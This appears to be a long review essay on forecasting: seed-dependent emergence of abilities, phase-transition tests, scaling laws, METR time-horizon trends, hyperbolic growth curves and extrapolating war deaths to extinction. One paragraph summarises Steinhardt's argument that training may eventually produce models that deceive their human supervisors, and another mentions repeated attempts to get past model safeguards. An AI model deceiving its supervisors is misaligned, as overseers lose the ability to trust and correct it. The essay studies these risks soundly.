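Most plots of ability against size show one training run per size, but training involves chance because a random seed sets the network's starting connections and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add long numbers, using 200 seeds at each size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

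At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could handle the longer numbers and a group that failed. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size, but the share of runs with at least 20 percent accuracy mostly rose gradually. A plot of one seed per size could therefore show a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the seeds. Scoring didn't create the split, since the two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst token in each answer.

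Models also needed a minimum size to succeed. No model with a single layer succeeded, however wide it was. Successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers or, in the experiments that varied width, two attention heads (components that select which earlier tokens the model uses) per layer. Most runs did not succeed until models were well above these sizes.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same split in real language models by resetting the last layers of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and training 80 versions on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, the versions with 0.5 billion parameters formed two groups, one that learned the task and one that failed, while all those with 1.5 billion learned it. But the failing group scored near zero, well below the 25 percent expected from random guessing, so the groups differed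 mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is far from a dangerous ability.

Their grammar experiment is more relevant to safety. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. Three-layer models got about 70 percent of new cases right. Most six-layer models got 100 percent, but some got zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Larger models were more systematic, but chance still determined which rule they followed, and the training examples for the task couldn't show which one a model had learned.

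Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked at when abilities appear during training and what changes inside the model. They used Pythia, a set of language models whose developers had saved copies throughout training, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to supply the final 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but at smaller sizes some seeds never did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds.

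The probability a model gave the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. At the same point, several attention heads went from spreading attention almost evenly to following recognizable patterns. For instance, one attended to the previous token, and another found the token to copy.

To test whether these patterns caused the gain, Baherwani and colleagues took the last copy that failed and made 16 of its heads use the attention patterns from the first copy that succeeded, changing nothing else. This recovered most of the missing ability, and it also worked on three other tasks. So the older copy lacked the right attention patterns but already had nearly everything else it needed.

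This is much stronger evidence than a steep curve, because it comes from changing the proposed cause. But the saved copies were usually 1,000 training steps apart, so "abrupt" means within that interval. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they were testing. They tested only elementary tasks, on models with fewer than a billion parameters, and they leave open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way.

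Together, the two studies replace the idea of a critical size with a probability of success that rises with size. The result from any one small model is therefore weaker evidence. If ten training runs all fail, the chance of success at that size could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A developer would need 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success when the true rate is 5 percent, and few can afford that except with very small models. But the same finding undermines the claim that abilities arrive with no warning, because a few lucky models may succeed at sizes far smaller than a typical model needs. Below the minimum size, however, no number of seeds would help.

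### What a phase transition would require

Many researchers call these jumps phase transitions. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, object that a steep curve at one size is far from sufficient, since a smooth change can look steep too. They adopt a sequence of tests from physics, any of which the claim could fail:

1. Choose a measure of system size and an order parameter, a quantity that shows how ordered the system is, as magnetization does for a magnet.
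2. Check that the change gets sharper in larger systems and happens at about the same point in all of them.
3. Check that random variation near that point keeps growing with size instead of levelling off.
4. Only then ask what type of transition it is.

Their networks learned addition on a clock face with p hours, where p is a prime number. They took p as the size, and varied the share of all possible sums that the network saw in training. Their order parameter m measures how far the network's internal activity is concentrated in its five strongest patterns. For the second test they calculated

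U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets are averages over 50 seeds. If there is a transition, the curves of U for different sizes should all cross near the same point.

The curves crossed near a training share of 0.39. In a follow-up with larger primes and more closely spaced shares, the crossings were closer together, near 0.42. Variation between seeds also kept growing with p. A power law fit this growth better than the one levelling-off curve that Bi and colleagues tried, but another such curve might fit better. They could not determine the type of transition, because the values of U for the largest primes suggested a discontinuous one, but the runs did not split into the two groups expected from such a transition.

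This is the most careful case considered here for a phase transition in a neural network, but it doesn't imply that language models have a critical size, because the "size" in it is that of the arithmetic problem. Bi and colleagues kept the network the same throughout. Other researchers who apply physics to grokking also describe unfinished work. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (October 2026) notes that quantities such as temperature have no established counterpart in what researchers measure in training. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (May 2026) tests three model sizes but states that its data are too sparse for a full data collapse.

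*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) falls well short of this standard. Hong and Hong trained a model of 3.6 million parameters on a small collection of Shakespeare's text, with five seeds. Around training steps 230 to 250, the model's output changed from fragments to real words, and the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. They tested only one model size, so their results can't show whether the change would be sharper in larger models, and they leave that test to future work.

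They argue that the change cannot be an artifact of scoring because several independent measures changed together. But all the measures come from the same generated text, and arithmetic explains part of the result. Their main measure is the variance of the number of correct words in each stretch of 21 words, divided by the mean. If a share q of the words is correct and the correct words fall at random, the mean is 21q and the variance is 21q(1 − q), so the ratio is 1 − q. For incorrect words, the ratio is q. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the ratio therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.2 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.8 for incorrect ones.

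Hong and Hong report this kind of reversal and interpret it as the model reorganizing itself, but any improvement in spelling, even a gradual one, would produce it. The formula doesn't explain why several measures moved so quickly around step 250, so something may well have changed fast, but calling that change a phase transition adds nothing yet.

### A stricter definition of emergence

Even a well-established jump in test scores would not meet the definition that Krakauer and colleagues use, which requires a new, shorter description of the system. They list five conditions and say that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

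- adding components produces a new internal organization
- the system changes rapidly at a critical point, and the new state has a new description
- the system makes use of compressed internal representations
- it finds a new "alphabet" of basic elements for encoding regularities
- it can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones

Krakauer and colleagues give the contrasting example of a computer program that works only once a programmer has added its final loop. Its performance jumps from nothing to complete success, but nobody would call the result emergent. Researchers have to look inside a language model to distinguish it from such a program. A better candidate for emergence is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to form an internal picture of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about this example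 too, because another study described that picture as a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

The Pythia experiments partly meet this definition. They identify a change inside the model and show that it affects behaviour, but a set of attention patterns for one prompt is not a compact theory of the model. Krakauer and colleagues also object to the comparison with boiling water, because temperature is one number, whereas the "scale" of a language model stands for an enormous body of text and billions of connections.

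This definition is useful for deciding whether a network has reorganized itself, but it is a poor guide to danger. A model that could design a pathogen by combining thousands of memorized rules might meet none of the five conditions and still do as much harm as one that met them all.

### Which parts of the risk argument need no physics

Three claims rely on the physics of phase transitions: that an ability appears at a critical model size, that growing fluctuations will precede a dangerous ability, and that a transition seen in one network will recur in others. The experiments on language models don't yet support any of these claims.

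The argument about what training rewards does not depend on any of this. In *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, a follow-up to his earlier essay, Steinhardt proposes that if an ability would help a model reach a lower training loss, it will probably appear eventually, even if current models show little of it. The abilities that worry him most are deceiving human supervisors and choosing actions for their long-term consequences. His argument gives no date and does not require these abilities to appear suddenly. People can dispute it by examining whether a particular training method rewards deception, which is more useful than debating whether neural networks resemble magnets.

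The warning about tests also holds without physics, because it follows from ordinary probability. The earlier model that gets each token right half the time would probably fail all 100 questions in a test of ten-token answers, because the test is too small to reliably detect such a low success rate. But someone who could make 1,000 independent attempts and recognize a correct answer would have a 62 percent chance of getting at least one.

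An ability that appears suddenly may still have been detectable earlier. Giving credit for each step would have revealed the ability in that example. Training several small models from different seeds can reveal an ability that most of them lack. An intervention like the one on Pythia can reveal how close a failing model is to success, although that one required a later copy that had already succeeded. A developer who has only watched one small model fail at a complete task has little basis for calling the next model safe.

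## Extrapolating growth curves and neural scaling laws

A curve can fit every observation and still forecast badly, because a good fit is evidence only about the range the data cover. The forecast from one famous growth curve gave an exact date, which has now passed.

### A population law that expired in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They fitted them with

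N(t) = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7 percent. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and the population becomes infinite. They gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, which Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes as a joke, although the curve and its stated error of 5.5 years were real results.

This kind of growth is called hyperbolic. An exponentially growing population doubles at fixed intervals, but here each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call the end of that time a finite-time singularity.

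The table compares the formula with later population figures. The figures up to 1999 are from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2020 | 27 | under 8 |

For almost 40 years the forecast did well, and if anything it was too low. In 1987 Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

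The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than the total did. The formula implies an annual growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t) in year t, which rises from 1.7 percent in 1968 to 2.1 percent in 1980 and 14 percent in 2020. The real rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. So the process behind the curve had changed about 25 years before the total population fell below the curve. When relying on a growth curve, it therefore helps to track the rate as well as the total.

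The curve also had to fail before its date for purely biological reasons. It implies population growth of 53 percent in 2025. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of the population, so each would have needed to have more than two babies that year, on average.

### Why growth left the curve

*End of the world in 2026?* blames the formula's lack of any limit on resources. That is a real omission, but population growth slowed for another reason, which is easier to see in a model by the economist Michael Kremer. Johansen and Sornette summarize its three assumptions:

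1. Output per person stays at subsistence level, so any extra output supports more people.
2. Output depends on the number of workers and on technology.
3. Technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, because more people have more ideas.

Together these make the growth rate of the population L proportional to L itself:

dL/dt = c · L²

The solution is a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, very close to the fitted 0.99. This mechanism works well for most of history, but its first assumption stopped holding. Roodman notes that over roughly the last century, women in most of the world have had fewer children while living standards have risen. People used the extra output to become richer instead of more numerous. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth theory combined with this demographic change can explain both the long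 acceleration and the steady growth that followed in the richest economies.

The law failed even though it had a plausible cause and about 2,000 years of data behind it. No one could have learned from the fit that people would start having smaller families.

### Later singularities

Johansen and Sornette extended the analysis to world economic output and six stock indices, and concluded that all of them pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. The date is less certain than that margin suggests. When they fitted a simple power law with the date as a free parameter, they got 2078 for population and about 2067 for two American stock indices, and they called such dates "still not very reliable". They got dates in the 2050s by adding oscillations that speed up towards the end, which gives the curve more parameters.

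They stated clearly that nothing would become infinite. In their view, a singularity signals a change of regime, and friction and the finite size of the Earth blur it, just as finite size blurs a critical point in physics. They therefore read the slowdown since 1970 as a sign that the transition had begun. On this reading, both faster and slower growth support the theory, so it is hard to say which population figures would have counted against it.

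Their stock market forecast was easier to check. They predicted that the Dow Jones index would reach between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised taking this with a "hand-full of salt". The index ended 2020 at about 30,600, passed 36,000 late in 2021 and ended 2025 below 50,000, so it would have to more than double in 2026 to reach 100,000.

Geoffrey West, who worked on the theories of metabolism and city growth, reaches a singularity from urban scaling. If a city's growth depends on its output, and output rises as population to the power β, then

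dN/dt = c · N^β

and for β above 1 the population becomes infinite after 1/((β − 1)r) years, where r is the current growth rate. With r at 3 percent and β at 1.12, that is about 280 years. With β at 1.05 it is about 670 years, and with β at 1 it never happens. City boundaries alone can shift β by this much, so the formula can't supply a useful date. West doesn't expect the singularity to arrive either. He argues that societies postpone it through major innovations, which must come faster and faster. The Santa Fe Institute quotes him as saying that this is obviously unsustainable, because people would eventually need something like an industrial revolution every year.

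Roodman's version is the most careful. He fitted gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019 with a model that includes random shocks. From a 2019 start, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10^69.

That last number describes the model and is almost no evidence about the world. Even a 10 percent chance that the model is wrong about the future would matter far more. Roodman states that his ranges leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. He also tested the model against history by fitting it to the data up to each date and measuring how surprising the next figure was. Growth in the 19th century was faster than the model predicted, and growth since 1990 has been slower. A simple power law drawn through his data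 puts the world economy at 500 trillion dollars in 2037, which would require average growth of about 11 percent a year from 2019, compared with less than 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

When he also added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is unstable over the long run and could go in very different directions. The evidence supports this conclusion much better than it supports any particular date for an explosion.

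### Whether AI could restart the acceleration

Roodman considers AI the most plausible channel for another economic explosion. The argument is reasonable because AI could restore the step that broke in Kremer's model. If computers can do research, extra output can again fund more researchers, however many children people have. But the case for this depends on what AI systems can do and how hard new ideas are to find. The old growth curve adds little evidence, since the mechanism that produced it has stopped working and the proposed replacement is new.

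A feedback loop need not lead to a singularity either. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that improvement becomes infinite in finite time only if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero. If the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into 24 months. If training and testing always take at least a month, there is no singularity, but after about two years a new generation still arrives every month, so the scenario is hardly any safer.

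Models of invention give similar results. If inventors combine existing inventions, the number of possible pairs grows as the square of the number of inventions, which could produce hyperbolic growth. In *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) found that a singularity can emerge only under some conditions, which depend on how many earlier technologies an invention needs and how quickly old ones fall out of use.

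### What neural scaling laws say

Neural scaling laws are better founded than these growth curves because researchers can train new models to test them. The most widely used one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularized in 2022, gives the pretraining loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the irreducible loss, which would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. The computing power used in training is proportional to N times D. If that computing power is split between N and D in the best way, the reducible loss (the part above E) falls as computing power to the power −αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both about 0.35, ten times the computing power removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the computing power.

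Theorists have proposed several explanations for the power law. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues give a geometric one. Suppose the data lie on a d-dimensional surface, and a network with N parameters can divide it into about N patches, each about N^(−1/d) wide. The error depends on the width, so the exponent is inversely proportional to d.

Eric Michaud and colleagues instead derive the scaling exponent from how often different skills are needed in the text. They assume that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and that larger models learn more skills, beginning with the most common. After a model has learned n skills, the loss from the remaining ones is roughly proportional to n^−a.

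Both accounts yield the same kind of curve for total loss, so the curve can't show which is right, but they have different implications for safety. If the geometric account is right, a model improves a little at everything as it grows. If the skills account is right, the smooth curve averages over many separate steps, and a rare but dangerous skill could appear at a late step.

The best evidence that models of different sizes share a common behaviour comes from Shikai Qiu and colleagues' 2025 work on scaling collapse. They plotted each model's reducible loss against the compute used so far in training, dividing both by their final values. When models were trained with a near-optimal balance of size and data, the curves for different sizes fell on top of one another. With a learning rate that decayed during training, the curves differed less than those from two runs of the same model with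 different random seeds. The collapse failed when the training settings were scaled badly, so it is a useful check on those settings during training. But it applies only within a family of models trained with the same recipe.

### Fits that researchers had to correct

Scaling laws have nevertheless misled people about how to build models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of training text. By their estimate, a developer with 100 times the computing power should train a model about 29 times as large. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, which would make the model ten times as large. Developers had therefore trained several large models of that period on too little text. Later work traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters and how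 to tune small models.

Hoffmann's formula, known as the Chinchilla law after the model his team built with it, also needed correction. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published plot and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit raised β from 0.28 to 0.37 and E from 1.69 to 1.82. It also agreed better with the team's advice to scale model size and data together, so the practical conclusion still held.

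Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, explain why neural scaling laws are easy to get wrong. They trained many small models with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations the law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. A scaling law therefore describes the best model that developers could train at each size, which may not be the one they trained.

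The law held over about a factor of ten in model size. Beyond that range, fits to different samples of the same kind of data diverged, mainly because they gave different estimates of the irreducible loss. Assumptions about the irreducible loss can reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs that differ in where the network rescales its internal signals. The design that did worse in the experiments would eventually overtake the other, at sizes nobody had tested, if each had its own irreducible loss, but it would never catch up if they shared one.

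Extrapolation can work over a much longer range when developers control the whole process. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted one measure of one planned model, the final loss of GPT-4, from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It had designed its training methods to behave predictably, and it used the same methods for the small models as for the large one.

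Some researchers fit more flexible curves to irregular results. Rish (2023), in *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, reports that smoothly broken power laws, whose slopes can change, seem to fit nearly every published result, including some where performance gets worse before it gets better. These curves are useful for describing data but harder to use for forecasting, because data from before a bend provide little information about where the bend will come.

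### From loss to abilities and harm

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave most questions about risk unanswered, because loss is an average over all the text. Suppose a dangerous skill affects one token in a million, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss then falls by 0.000005, which is far too little to notice in a fitted curve.

Extrapolation has a correspondingly poor record on particular tasks. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study, which some of them co-wrote, that found as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably. On others, performance jumped, declined or followed a U shape. Better scoring methods remove some of this irregularity but not all of it, as in the dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly.

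More encouragingly, models with equal loss tend to have similar abilities. This holds across designs as well as sizes, so it helps a developer choose between two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. But it breaks down when the training data change, and it covers only pretraining. Companies regularly change their data, train models further with reinforcement learning, and give them tools. How much harm results then depends on who uses the system and what safeguards exist, and the formula includes neither.

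### Power laws from repeated attempts

Another scaling law concerns how often a model succeeds if it can try a problem many times. Researchers had found that the average failure rate falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts, k, both for mathematics problems and for attempts to get past a model's safeguards. This was puzzling, because if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is

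(1 − p)^k

which falls exponentially. In 2025 Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the power law comes from the mixture of easy and hard problems. The table gives the share of problems still unsolved in two imaginary tests.

| Attempts | Every problem has p = 0.5 | p spread evenly between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.1% |

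In the second test, the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1), which is a power law for large k. After many attempts, only problems with a tiny p remain unsolved, so the hardest problems determine the slope. More generally, if the share of problems with a success rate below p grows as p^b when p is small, the unsolved share falls as k^(−b).

This explanation also improves forecasts. Schaeffer and colleagues first estimated the spread of success rates, and their predictions of the exponent had about a tenth of the error of fitting the curve directly. The explanation also shows where the power law should stop. If the hardest problem has a success rate of 1 in 10,000, failures start to fall exponentially after about 10,000 attempts. If some problems are impossible for the model, the curve levels off. The exponent is specific to a particular model and test, so a company can't apply an exponent measured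 on mathematics problems to attacks on its safeguards.

### Trends in calendar time

Many forecasts of AI skip these inputs and extrapolate a trend over time. The best known comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can check the answers.

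A scaling law describes what happens if a developer uses more computing power, whereas extrapolating a time trend also requires assuming that spending will keep growing, and chips, algorithms and training methods will keep improving, at their past pace. For example, under the scaling law above, quadrupling computing power every year removes about 22 percent of the reducible loss annually, but doubling it removes only about 12 percent. A slowdown in investment could therefore change the time trend without affecting the scaling law.

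METR's trend has already sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a doubling time of 129 days from METR's later fit for the period since 2023, with a 95 percent range of 104 to 158 days.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how much a forecast depends on the assumed pace of progress. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra guessed 24 to allow for faster recent progress. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 66, and Cotra raised the year-end guess to more than 100.

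In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's next round of evaluations. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Starting from five hours in November 2025, the long-run trend, which doubles every 210 days, gives about 16 hours a year later, and the recent trend, which doubles every 135 days, gives about 32. So the recent trend did fairly well over a year, or nearly three doublings, while the long-run trend gave less than half the reported horizon. The comparison is loose because METR has added longer tasks to its tests, and its earlier set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

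More elaborate curves do not settle which pace to use. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, one of them hyperbolic, to four measures of progress and tested each curve on data not used to fit it. Three measures had accelerated, and two straight lines described them best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for models that reason at length before answering. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't identify a precise growth rate. The break between the two lines came from a change in how developers train models, which no earlier trend line reflected.

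*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that if nothing else is known about a process, the median estimate of how much longer it will continue is how long it has lasted so far. This is a sensible warning to people who expect AI progress to level off at any moment. But in 1960 hyperbolic population growth had lasted for almost 2,000 years, and the growth rate peaked eight years later. Under this rule, the probability of a break that soon was about 0.4 percent. The rule is a starting point for someone with no other information, but demographers who studied birth rates knew more than the trend's age.

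Extending METR's trend also changes what it measures. Going from a 40-hour task to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, which is about 20 months at the current pace and more than three years at the old one. But Cotra doubts that a year-long task is a single task in the way that debugging a program is. Most such projects consist of shorter pieces that different people can do in parallel, so the time a human needs would no longer measure difficulty. Models that reliably handle week-long tasks might complete much longer projects without further improvement, or might fail because nobody has divided up the work well.

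The trend also doesn't cover every kind of work. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trend gives good reason to expect AI to complete longer software tasks within the next year. But predicting when AI will be able to direct its own research requires evidence about its judgment, which the time horizon doesn't measure.

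## Extrapolating from small disasters to extinction

Nobody has data on human extinction, so some forecasters fit a curve to smaller disasters and extend it until the death toll reaches eight billion. They usually start with wars, because historians have kept long records of them. People have used the tail of this curve to support a fairly high estimate of extinction risk from war, and to argue that a common kind of estimate of the risk from AI is far too high.

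### The sizes of wars

In the mid-20th century, the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the death tolls of wars follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on the battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A density exponent of 1.53 fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths well. The tail index is therefore 0.53, which means that a toll ten times as large is still about 30 percent as likely. (A lognormal remains a plausible alternative.)

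Clauset puts the chance of another war at least as deadly as the Second World War at 43 percent per century. That figure hardly depends on the curve fitted to war sizes, because a simple count gives almost the same result. One of the 95 wars in the data was that large, and a new war began every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 per century. The chance of at least one such war in a century is then 1 − (94/95)^52, or 42 percent.

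The curve matters for wars larger than any on record. Under Clauset's fit, the share of wars with more than x battle deaths is

(51/95) · (x / 7,061)^(−0.53)

By this formula, about 1 war in 1,000 would reach a billion battle deaths, and about 3 in 10,000 would reach eight billion. Clauset's own forecast, reported in the magazine Nautilus, is a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a 5 percent chance of one within 400 years.

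The political scientist Bear Braumoeller got the same figure from his own fit, and Stephen Clare used it in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If a war started every two years, there would be about 38 wars by 2100 and a 1.2 percent chance that one of them would reach eight billion deaths. Clare lowered this to 0.95 percent to allow for the possibility that wars have become less likely since 1945.

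It is hard to tell whether the risk of large wars has changed. Ten wars with more than 26,625 battle deaths began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. Clauset calculates that if the risk had never changed, a period at least as quiet as the second would occur by chance 62 percent of the time. The post-war pattern would have to last about another century to be statistically significant.

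Clare's estimate extends the curve to a toll 480 times that of the largest war in the data. Eight billion battle deaths can't happen, because most people aren't soldiers. But civilians have died in roughly equal numbers, so a smaller battle toll might be enough for extinction. One critic objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90 percent of humanity was dead. In a follow-up, Clare and Rani Martin argued that nuclear and biological weapons have removed the technological limits that once kept wars small. This is a good reason to think an extinction-level war is possible, but the sizes of wars fought with rifles and artillery are weak evidence of how probable it is.

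### How wars escalate

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, examined how wars since 1946 became large. They divided each year's battle deaths in a war by the previous year's. In civil wars, 44 percent of these ratios were exactly 1, mostly because the source often spreads a war's total evenly over several years. Otherwise, deaths were about as likely to rise by a given factor as to fall by it, and they sometimes rose tenfold or a hundredfold from one year to the next. Simulated wars built from such changes reproduced the historical range of sizes, while simulations without escalation produced too few large wars.

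The same study shows how a heavy tail can end. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large, which limits their total size. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in wars between states, but they had only 97 yearly changes from 18 of those wars, none of them close to the size of the Second World War. They would have missed a tendency to de-escalate that appears only at a hundred million deaths.

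### The generalised Pareto distribution

Vasco Grilo replied to Clare that tails usually thin out faster than a power law before they reach extinction, and that forecasters should use a curve that allows for this. The usual candidate is the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes only events above a high threshold. If w is the amount by which an event exceeds the threshold, the chance of a larger excess is

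(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with a tail index of 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−w/σ). If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|. A theorem shows that the tails of a wide class of distributions approach this form as the threshold rises, but it doesn't determine how high the threshold must be for a good fit.

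The table shows how much depends on ξ. Here, a year counts as extreme if war kills at least 0.1 percent of humanity, and σ is also 0.1 percent.

| Shape ξ | Chance that an extreme year kills at least 1% | At least 10% | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| 0 | 0.01% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| −0.1 | practically 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grilo first fitted the worst tenth of the years from 1816 to 2014, measuring battle deaths as a share of world population. An ordinary power law gave an extinction risk of 0.0122 percent a year, almost the same as Clare's estimate. The fitted generalised Pareto had a negative ξ and gave a risk of exactly zero. Grilo's preferred estimate, the median of the 100 best-fitting types of curve, was about 6 in 100 trillion a year.

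But 102 types of curve each accounted for at least 99.7 percent of the variation in the data, and their estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from zero to 15.7 percent a year. At the upper end, humanity would almost certainly die out within a few decades. Because all these curves fit so well, we can't tell from the data which estimate is right. Clauset said that nobody should believe such estimates are accurate in the extreme tail.

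*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) used a longer record, from 1400 to 2000, that includes civilian deaths, and this time the generalised Pareto gave the higher estimate. It gave 0.035 percent a year, nearly three times Clare's figure, while the ordinary power law gave zero. Switching to the more flexible curve therefore doesn't reliably lower the estimate.

Grilo considered the generalised Pareto a poor fit to the longer record and instead fitted ordinary power laws to smaller and smaller sets of the worst years. The estimated annual risk was about 1 in 8,000 with the worst 48 percent of years, 1 in 100,000 with only the years in which conflict killed more than about 0.1 percent of humanity, and 1 in 100 billion with the worst 32 years. Grilo gives the most weight to the most extreme years, which are the closest to extinction but also the noisiest part of the data. Years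 of the same war are not independent observations, and the very worst years fall during the Thirty Years' War in the early 17th century, so the 32 years may represent only a handful of conflicts. The years of that war rank first because Grilo scaled up the older death tolls, based on the data compiler's rough guess that records from 1400 capture 3 to 5 percent of deaths. Without that correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

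### The effect of an upper bound

A power law assigns some probability to wars that kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, removed this flaw. They studied 565 conflicts since AD 1, included civilian deaths, and scaled the tolls to today's population. Their estimate of ξ was about 1.59, a tail index of 0.63, which would make the average toll infinite. They therefore transformed each toll y into

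z = L − H · ln((H − y) / (H − L))

where L is the threshold and H is the world population. When y is far below H, z is almost equal to y. As y approaches H, z goes to infinity. They fitted the generalised Pareto to z and translated the result back into deaths. For conflicts above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, the average toll came out finite, at 37 million. That is about twice the average in the historical record, which is too short to contain many of the worst cases.

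The upper bound changes the risk of near-extinction less than one might expect. With Cirillo and Taleb's fitted values, a conflict above the threshold has a 0.7 percent chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity, a 0.11 percent chance of killing 90 percent and a 0.07 percent chance of killing 99 percent. The chance of killing everyone is exactly zero, but only because the formula maps that death toll to infinity. A forecast of zero can therefore result from the mathematics of the bound, without any evidence that something would stop a war before it killed everyone.

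### How tails differ between hazards

War has an unusually heavy tail, so extrapolating from another hazard gives a very different answer. Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch examined more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and found a density exponent of about 2.4. Extending that curve to eight billion deaths gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over 50 years. But the exponent drifted between about 1.75 and 2.75 over the period they studied.

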